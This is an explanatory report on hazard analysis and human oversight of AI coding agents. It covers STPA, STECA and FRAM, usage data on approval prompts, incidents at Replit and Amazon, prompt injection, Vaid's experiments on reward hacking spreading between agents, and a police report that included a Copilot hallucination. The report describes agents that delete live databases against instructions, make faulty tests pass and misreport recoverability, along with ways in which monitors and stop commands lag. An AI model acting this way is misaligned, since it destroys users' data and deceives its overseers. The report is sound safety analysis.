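Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods first. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would follow. To build a *fault tree*, they start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods suit machines whose parts wear out or break.

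An FMEA of the discharge letters would probably identify invented doses and server outages as possible failures. It could easily miss the letter drafted at eleven, because no part failed. The tool copied the record accurately, the pharmacist was right to stop the medicine, and the doctor signed a letter that was correct when the tool wrote it. Fault trees have the further drawback of needing a clear triggering event, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of control may not have one. They also rejected estimating a probability for each step towards a catastrophe, since there is no agreed list of steps and there are no past catastrophes to count.

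Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson helped to create the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence, so this is best read as the developers' own assessment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent inside an AI developer, with the theft of company secrets as the loss. Mylius is more cautious and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. On cost, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. The pilot shows that a small team can get useful results, but it analysed the reliability of an online service, so the cost for an AI company could be quite different.

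### From outdated safeguards to a late stop command

The control structure in the Carlucci study has three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the agents, software engineers give them tasks, and the agents change the company's codebase. The researchers list six losses and eight hazards, and illustrate the method with hazard H-4, in which the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works.

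Rismani and colleagues had already found that hazard analyses of AI systems need an extra class of loss scenario, in which retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. Traditional STPA rarely covers such scenarios because most of the systems it was built for have fixed capabilities.

Carlucci and colleagues derive constraints from H-4. The safeguards must match the model at all times. If they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model to work they can cover. If harm has already occurred, the company must stop the model, audit what it did and keep it switched off until someone tests the safeguards against its demonstrated abilities.

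The unsafe control action that they trace to H-4 is a stop command that comes too late. The safety team shuts down an agent after the agent has already produced harmful output. A stop command is itself a safeguard, and one that takes effect only after the damage does not match the agent it is meant to control. The study connects four kinds of loss scenario to the late command:

- **Slow procedures.** The team correctly sees that it should stop the agent, but the company's decision process takes too long.
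- **Delayed feedback.** A warning exists, but it is waiting in a queue or has been lost on the way.
- **Too much information.** The warning reaches the team among a mass of routine reports.
- **Output that has already spread.** Other automated systems have picked up the agent's work, so stopping the agent no longer undoes the harm.

These delays matter because an agent can keep making changes until someone stops it. In the sources that the researchers collected, OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes before review, and Anthropic describes a human review capacity of roughly 30 summaries a week. An agent that makes a change every two minutes would make 15 changes in the half hour before a reviewer sees the warning. If the reviewer then needs an hour to get approval for the stop command, the total would reach 45, even if the monitor worked as intended and the reviewer and manager made no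 mistakes.

A company could cut the delay by letting any reviewer stop an agent without asking permission. But reviewers would then be more likely to stop an agent that is working normally, which is another unsafe control action in the study. An abrupt stop can leave an operation half finished, and after a false alarm colleagues may be slower to issue or obey the next stop command. Under the study's constraints, the company instead slows down an agent that outpaces its overseers, or holds back its output until they catch up. The company then loses some of the speed for which it adopted the agent.

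The researchers left the column for wrong duration blank for all seven control actions. This is mostly defensible, since stopping an agent is a single command, and a permission that stays open too long appears in their table as a change made too late. But Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to recheck any type they have marked not applicable. Writing code and running commands can go on for hours, so duration is worth rechecking for those actions.

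Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards, but argue that such methods are valuable because other people can inspect each judgement. They also used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked these, and had a separate instance of the model group them into 35 general types. The types include automation bias, normalisation of deviance, and a controller who assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem. They describe the results as candidates because a model can influence which scenarios people consider.

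In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran their STPA tool on models from five vendors and got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of the disagreement between models was only in wording, since agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points when they matched items by meaning instead of by shared words. A long list of unsafe control actions is therefore weak evidence of a thorough analysis, and two lists that look different may overlap considerably.

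### STECA and the gaps in published plans

An STPA needs a control structure, and analysts who work from outside a company may have to guess at parts of it. *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) helps them identify what a plan leaves out. Cody Fleming introduced STECA in an MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*. It starts from a *concept of operations*, a document describing who will control what in a planned system and what information they will receive. Fleming (2015) writes in *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* that the aim is to find hazardous scenarios and undocumented assumptions early.

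AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company, using safety frameworks, risk reports and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks. They checked whether each control loop was complete, whether someone was responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers could coordinate. Where the documents did not cover a governance question, the researchers recorded a gap instead of assuming a plausible answer.

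The analysis produced about 50 points to resolve. The documents cover monitoring, restricted access and code review in fair detail, and the open questions there are mostly about quantity, such as whether human reviewers have enough time for the number of changes. They contain much less about who sets the policies and who coordinates the work.

The researchers could find nobody in charge of four control actions: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, pausing or restricting the model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, which leaves little time to decide who should report it.

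A related gap is that the documents describe four enforcement mechanisms, including access controls and the restricted environments in which agents run, but name nobody who writes or updates the policies behind them. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so each of a series of small permission changes could look reasonable while nobody examines their combined effect.

The researchers also found that authority is unbalanced, because a named safety officer can approve temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but the documents name no equivalent person who can narrow a deployment. The study's own list of control relationships weakens this finding somewhat, since it includes decisions by the safety officer that can restrict the scope of deployment. It remains unclear who can pull back a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

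Gaps in the public documents may not exist inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a long-running model after internal use exposed failures that its tests had missed, so somebody at OpenAI had the authority to restrict a deployment that year. Carlucci and colleagues therefore claim only that outsiders cannot check whether the missing owners exist, and that companies should either name them or explain why the plan works without them.

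The same exercise would take a hospital an afternoon. Its plan for the discharge-letter tool might name the doctor who signs the letters, the supplier who installs updates and the manager who can extend the tool to another ward. If the plan did not name anyone who can withdraw the tool from a ward, the hospital should decide who can before the tool produces a bad letter.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

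A complete plan with a named owner for every task can still fail in use. Analysts use the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, to study how this happens when no single part breaks down. They divide the work into activities, called *functions*, and describe each one by up to six aspects. The table shows these aspects for signing a discharge letter.

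| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it works on | The draft letter |
| Output | The result | The signed letter |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The team has settled the patient's medicines |
| Resource | What it uses up | The doctor's time |
| Control | What regulates how people do it | The hospital's rules for checking drafts |
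| Time | Any time limits | The patient's transport leaves at four |

The output of one function can be the input, control or another aspect of the next, and variation spreads along these links. For example, it is normal for a ward round to end late, for a pharmacist to cover two wards, or for transport to come early. If all three happen on the same afternoon, the doctor may sign a letter before anyone has settled the medicines.

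Carlucci and colleagues divided the use of coding agents into six functions:

- **Developing software with an agent.** A developer sets the task, approves some of the agent's steps and submits the result.
- **Writing and running code.** The agent does the work and explains what it has done.
- **Integrating the code.** Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer determine whether the change enters the codebase.
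- **Monitoring the agent.** Automated monitors and a human analyst assess the agent's sessions for risk.
- **Providing infrastructure.** A technical team supplies computing power, access and logs.
- **Setting policies.** Managers and safety staff decide on permissions, review requirements and the thresholds for alerts.

Most of the risk is concentrated at integration, where the reviewer has the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, and the company's review rules. In principle, the reviewer also has a risk score from the monitors. But Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that happens after a session ends, so the score may arrive when the code is already in use.

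The researchers then asked what would happen if several functions were at the poor end of their acceptable range together. They found four patterns.

#### Controls that drift together

One set of policies governs developers, agents, reviewers and monitors. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. The number of changes grows while review requirements stay the same. Each decision has a good reason, but the same pressures for speed and fewer false alarms drive them all, so every safeguard weakens at the same time.

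Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three independent checks each catch 90% of harmful changes. Only 1 harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check slips to 70%, 27 in 1,000 get through, but someone who looked at only one check would find that it still caught most harmful changes. In practice the result could be worse, because checks that rely on the same policies are likely to miss the same things.

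Rasmussen described departments that each weakened a safeguard without knowing what the others had done. In this pattern, a single policy team could see all the changes if someone has the job of looking at them together. The STECA findings suggest that this job may not be assigned to anyone.

#### A new model behind old safeguards

When a company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitors and the reviewers' expectations still fit the previous model. H-4 can therefore arise in a day without any drift. A company that checks its safeguards monthly could miss the change for weeks. It would need to retest its safeguards with each new model before staff start using it.

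#### Agent-written code as the baseline

Agents read the existing codebase before they add to it. As their contributions accumulate, more of the tests, documentation and examples reflect the agents' own judgements. If an agent tends to make a certain mistake, it can repeat that mistake in the tests that should catch it.

Discharge letters could develop the same problem. Suppose a draft wrongly records a penicillin allergy, the doctor misses it, and the signed letter goes into the patient's record. At the next admission the tool copies the allergy from the record, so a doctor who checks the new draft against the record will find that they agree.

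#### Review that starts from the agent's explanation

The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. Reviewers who read the explanation first tend to look for confirmation of it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that more time would not solve this, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's description of its own work. To test this, a company could have some reviewers read the code first and others read the explanation first, then compare what each group finds. Without such a comparison, the effect remains a plausible hypothesis, and the study does not measure how strong it is.

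#### How far the four patterns can be trusted

The researchers also developed two patterns that they later dropped. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other turned out to be ordinary software quality management. They also had to adapt FRAM, which normally treats technology as predictable, because a coding agent varies as much as a person does and works much faster.

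The weakest part of the analysis is its evidence about daily work. FRAM calls for direct observation of work as done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe work as imagined. The documents can show that one set of policies governs four activities. Someone would have to examine a company's own records to learn whether staff are loosening those policies, or how often developers approve an agent's steps without reading them.

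FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent or an employee to work against the controls, but FRAM would be the wrong method for studying one who did. STPA is more flexible. Leveson and Thomas extend it to security by having analysts consider whether an adversary could have caused each scenario.

### Measurements to follow a hazard analysis

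Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards or patterns because they had no data on how often any of them occurs, and they believed that estimates from public documents would look more precise than they were. Mylius similarly defends qualitative analysis because figures are least reliable for events that have never happened. A safety manager with a limited budget still has to set priorities. Because STPA links every unsafe control action to a loss, the manager can start with the actions that lead to the worst losses, but this ordering does not account for likelihood.

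A company needs figures from its own operations to estimate likelihood. The study recommends several that would work as drift indicators, each related to a problem found with the three methods.

| What to measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that the monitors cover | Use of agents has spread faster than monitoring |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | Stop commands come too late |
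| Number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity | Reviewers have less time for each change |
| Quality of review in a sample of changes | Reviewers are missing faults they used to catch |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions | Temporary exceptions have become permanent |

These figures would be poor at detecting when agent-written code becomes the baseline, because people who sample the quality of reviews would probably use the codebase's own tests, which the agents may have written. The study's constraints suggest addressing this by keeping some tests and evaluation criteria that the agents had no part in making.

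Current laws mostly require companies to publish a description of their safety framework. A description can show that a company has a review process, but not whether the reviewers can still keep up. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider requiring companies to report operational figures regularly. Some figures could help an attacker, so they propose that companies publish only totals or redacted versions and give the full data confidentially to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

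The hospital could collect similar figures without a regulator. It could count the letters each doctor signs in a shift, time how long it takes to correct a letter after a GP reports a mistake, and have a pharmacist compare a monthly sample with the patients' charts and prescriptions. It could also ask some patients, because the record may contain the tool's earlier errors, as in the allergy example. The hospital should start counting in the first weeks, while doctors are still reading every draft closely, because later figures will mean little without early ones to compare them with.

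## How software teams' checks on coding agents change with use

Carlucci and colleagues could not learn from public documents how often developers approve an agent's steps without reading them. Usage logs provide better evidence. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published several sets of figures in 2026 on how people supervise it. Reports of accidents at other companies describe what an unchecked step can do, which the logs leave out.

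### How a coding agent asks for approval

A coding agent works in small steps, such as reading a file, changing one, or running a *shell command*, a typed instruction that can start a program or delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. The user could accept, refuse, or give standing permission for commands of that kind.

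Standing permission can be as narrow as letting the agent run a code formatter or as broad as letting it run any Python program. The broader rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A developer who grants it to get through a morning of harmless scripts has also approved any Python script the agent writes next month. Users can also switch off the prompts altogether (*bypass mode*) with a setting that Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

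### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (stretches of work from start to stop), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

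The most experienced users in these curves are unusual. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have been keener on automation from the start. To find out whether individuals change, a researcher would have to follow the same people from their first session.

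Anthropic also found that its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is not directly comparable with the rise in interruptions, which was measured per turn and by how experienced users were, rather than per session over calendar time.

When the agent asks for approval, users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may come from different groups of users. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. They were evidently willing to object to something they could judge, although they may have rejected plans only because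 they wanted a different feature.

The acceptance rate leaves out requests already covered by a standing rule. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A company that tracked only the acceptance rate would miss this change.

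### Complacency or a different kind of supervision

These figures may reflect complacency. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber considered the 93% figure alongside the study of autonomy and found the evidence more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything".

Anthropic prefers the other reading, in which experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does roughly this. He keeps three or four sessions going in parallel and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work touches other teams. Focusing attention where mistakes would be serious is sensible, and Rasmussen would have recognised it as an adaptation to workload.

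The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, but once they switch off the prompts, they can only stop it by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise as people changed settings, even if they paid no more attention than before. Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

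Better data could separate the two readings:

| What to measure | If users have become complacent | If users now watch the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted dangerous actions that the same users stop, month by month | It falls. | It holds steady, even without step-by-step approval. |
| Timing of interruptions | Users step in after the damage. | Users step in before a damaging command runs. |
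| Work left unsupervised | It includes changes to live systems. | It is mostly work that users can undo. |
| Faults found later, per change | They increase. | They stay level or decrease. |

For a coding study it has published, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

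The fall within a session is consistent with growing complacency, but people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the fall may come from a change in who was still being tested by then. The starting point is more striking, because if testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, most of the failure came before any drift. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing the prompts with its own product.

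That product, *auto mode*, uses a *classifier*, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The experiment is therefore good evidence that step-by-step approval protected people poorly. It didn't test whether people would notice trouble in a session that ran without prompts, so it can't show that watching the whole session works any better.

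### Replit: an instruction with nothing behind it

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered himself.

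The agent had permission to change live data because, as SaaStr describes, Replit's applications used a single database for both development and real customers. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no technical barrier enforced it. This check was missing from the beginning, so the failure didn't depend on anyone becoming less vigilant, and "drift" is the wrong word for it.

Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, a better way to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's documentation now describes the separation as standard, with the agent's sessions connected to the development database. Separating the databases is a stronger remedy than giving the agent firmer instructions, because it still works when the agent ignores them. The agent's false report about the backup needs a different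 remedy. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's account, and a restore screen that doesn't depend on the agent would let users challenge such reports.

### Amazon: an agent with its operator's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that shows customers their spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times for *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. One senior employee called this and an earlier outage "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

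Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The event affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS.

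Both accounts describe someone whose access was too broad and an agent that could use all of it, so they conflict less than the argument over blame suggests. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment. But a second person normally had to approve such a change, and here that wasn't required. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained staff. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argued that safeguards added only afterwards are hard to reconcile with blaming user error. They fit quite well with an organisational failure, in which the user made a real mistake that the organisation had not guarded against.

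The case might also involve drift, but there is little evidence for it. Amazon had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and pressure of that kind could lead engineers to follow a review rule less strictly. To establish drift, an investigator would need records of how often engineers had let an agent change live systems on its own in the months before December.

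### Destructive commands in 2026

A year after the Replit deletion, Claude Opus 5 mistook another developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups saved only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, so nothing prevented it from acting on its mistake.

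Anthropic described an internal near miss in August 2026. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 *pods*, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Claude had enough access to do this, and nobody was approving each command because Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

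Anthropic had built the classifier with earlier cases from its internal incident log in mind. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent began deleting shared copies of the code. Such a vague request is easy to approve and to misread. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

The near miss appears in a product announcement, alongside two other successes and no failures. In an earlier test, which gives a better idea of its limits, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

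### Review time when the number of changes doubles

Amazon responded by adding another reviewer, and its retail division may have considered something similar. In March 2026, after several outages, a senior executive reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, also reports that Amazon denied any such requirement existed and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. A rule like this would take up reviewers' time, and a short calculation shows how quickly that time can run out.

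Suppose five reviewers in an invented team each have two hours a day for reviewing code, or 600 minutes between them. The time available for each change is

minutes per change = (number of reviewers × minutes each has) ÷ number of changes.

A team with ten hours a day for code review can spend 15 minutes on each of 40 changes. If agents double the number of changes to 80 and the team hires nobody, each change gets 7.5 minutes. If a manager then responds to an accident by requiring two reviewers for every change, each reviewer has 3.75 minutes per change. The approval log would look better than before because it would show two reviewers for every change.

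To have one reviewer spend the original 15 minutes on each change, the team would need ten reviewers, or four hours a day from each of the five. It could also divide its 600 minutes by risk, giving 15 minutes each to the 20 most dangerous changes and 5 minutes each to the other 60, but only if someone could identify the dangerous ones without a full review.

The doubling is an assumption. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more *pull requests* (changes submitted for review). In the invented team, that would mean 50 changes a day and 12 minutes to review each. Adopters may differ from other customers in other ways, so auto mode may not account for all of the increase. Because a team can count its own changes and reviewing hours, Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the number of changes against reviewers' capacity.

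### Rehberger's case that the industry has normalised a weakness

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in general. He was mainly concerned with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the system follows them. He argued that vendors know models do not reliably resist this but still let model output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and they become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

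Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed the argument. He added that prompt injection had not yet caused any economic harm that made headlines, and worried that people might not care until it did.

Normalisation requires an existing standard, repeated departures that people knew about, and acceptance of those departures because nothing bad had happened. It is doubtful that AI products as a whole had such a standard, because vendors never agreed on what an agent may do with untrusted text. Claude Code is a firmer case because it asked for permission by default, and Anthropic described skipping the prompts as unsafe in most situations. Departures were frequent, and Anthropic knew about them because it counted the sessions that started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines where the agent could do little damage, and those would not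 be meaningful departures.

Acceptance is harder to show because the usage figures do not record why people turned the prompts off. Rehberger's explanation is that "it worked last time", but many may have been tired of clicking. Supporting his account would require evidence such as a team's written decision to allow bypass mode because it had caused no trouble so far.

Anthropic's own conduct only partly fits his description. It dropped the routine prompt as its default, a retreat from human oversight of the kind he warned about. But it first compared people with the classifier and commissioned attacks from outside firms. One firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each system it tested. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automated check in OpenAI's Codex. An organisation that looks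 for failures before it changes a rule has better grounds for the change than one that relies on a year without known failures. Still, the evidence came from the company that wanted the change, and it compared the classifier with a typical user who clicks through prompts, which is a low standard.

Rehberger's warning therefore applies best to individual teams that grant broad permissions and never test them. Replit's shared database does not meet the criteria because no earlier standard had slipped. Amazon had a standard, the second approval, but the public record does not show that managers knew and accepted that engineers were working without it.

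### Vaid's experiments with teams of agents

Agents increasingly read one another's work, which can also spread bad precedents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests, and to stop and report if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

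When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but were not given the sentence.

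Seeing an accepted cheat made a large difference. Of the agents whose record contained one, 94% cheated too, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Later experiments varied what happened to the cheat:

- **Reversal.** When the record added that an audit had overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- **Rejection by a reviewer.** An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code in the record cheated.
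- **A warning from an honest agent.** If the record had not labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated after the warning. If it had already accepted the cheat, 82% did.

The cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again later in the same conversation.

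Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How often a first cheat occurs in ordinary work is unknown.

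Vaid's results resemble Challenger only in part. In both cases an acceptance became a precedent, but Vaid tested no people, and the agents had no equivalent of the shuttle's earlier safe flights. One label was enough for the agents, whereas NASA's engineers took years and a good deal of analysis to reach the same point. The record also contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. Agents may have copied some of the cheats simply because they worked, which would help explain why they copied rejected ones too.

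The practical risk for a software team is treating a passed test as approval. If an agent cheats to pass a test and a hurried reviewer lets the change into the shared code, later agents will find it there, apparently approved by the team. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and giving the team any warnings before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

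## West Midlands Police and the football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a safety committee in Birmingham a report on the risks of an upcoming football match. According to the report, the visiting club, Maccabi Tel Aviv, had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had never met. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web, and nobody who handled it afterwards removed it.

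Usage logs cover thousands of sessions but seldom show why people acted as they did. An official inquiry can investigate those reasons in a single case because it has access to the documents and the people involved. The Home Secretary asked the national police inspectorate to look into this case, and its head, Sir Andy Cooke, replied on 14 January 2026. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the main meetings. He described his views as preliminary.

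### The first decision and the written report

In England, a safety advisory group brings together the council, the police and other bodies to advise on event safety. The police run large operations through three levels of commander. The gold commander sets the strategy, the silver commander turns it into a plan, and each bronze commander handles one part of the operation, such as intelligence.

West Midlands Police at first planned to let Maccabi fans attend the match at Aston Villa. The force changed its mind after an online meeting with Dutch commanders, who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and after reading official Dutch reports on the disorder there.

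| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager runs a Copilot search on Maccabi's last match in Britain. The silver commander receives the result by email. |
| 1 October | An officer speaks to the Dutch commanders. |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group orally. |
| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale. The letter contains inaccurate claims about Amsterdam. |
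| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets. |
| 24 October | The group meets again. The force's written report for this meeting contains the invented match. |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans. |

The date of the Copilot search comes from a letter the police sent to MPs, which UK Parliament published. Cooke found the two oral briefings broadly accurate, apart from one officer's remark on 7 October about how many Palestinian flags people had burned in Amsterdam.

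The group met on 24 October after heavy public criticism of the ban, and the chair wanted members to consider the matter afresh. The invented match therefore appeared after the first decision, in a document meant to support a second one.

The report presented on 24 October cannot have caused the advice given on 16 October, although it may have helped to keep the ban in place. Several accounts nevertheless treat the report as a cause of the ban. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the ban to the false information in the report. The IOPC (2026), the national police conduct watchdog, wrote that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision".

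### Eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the written report, of which the West Ham match was the first.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023. | There was no such match. A police interviewee called it "an AI hallucination". |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days. | Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200. The force's own records of their briefing said about 2,000. |
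| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces. | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact. |
| Between 500 and 600 fans targeted Muslim communities. | Some fans targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinians as individuals, but not residential communities. |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags. | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags. The Dutch police described one flag pulled down. |
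| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | One official report mentions an assault on one driver. |
| They threw members of the public into the river. | People apparently from a pro-Palestinian group threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal. |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries. | One officer lost some hearing. |

Most of the last seven look like human reporting that somebody exaggerated, merged or reversed. The figure of 5,000 has at least two possible origins. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs that the figure was the silver commander's professional assumption about how many officers several days of policing would need.

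The inspectorate's letter connects only the West Ham match to AI. Five weeks later, the parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that AI had played a larger role. It cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query, and adds that some questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. At least one of the eight inaccuracies came from AI, but the total is unknown because the report does not identify these claims.

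### What would have changed without the AI error

Even if Copilot had not returned the West Ham match, the group would almost certainly have given the same advice on 16 October. The match did not feature in the oral briefings. After the silver commander received the search result on 5 September, the force continued planning for away fans to attend for almost four weeks. MPs identified the force's assessment of events in Amsterdam as the tipping point.

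It's also hard to see how the West Ham match could have decided the outcome of the second meeting. The sentence Cooke quotes doesn't allege any trouble at the match, while the claims about Amsterdam describe violence. By the time of that meeting, Maccabi had also announced that it would decline any tickets offered for its fans.

The AI-derived claims about Amsterdam are harder to assess. Some of them reached the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the first decision, and Cooke thought the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation. AI may therefore have contributed to the ban separately from the invented match.

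The commanders might have heard much the same thing without Copilot. Guildford told MPs that, according to the officer who spoke to the Dutch police, fans had targeted the Muslim community and people had ended up in the river. The Dutch police dispute this account. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so inspectors could not establish what the Dutch police had said.

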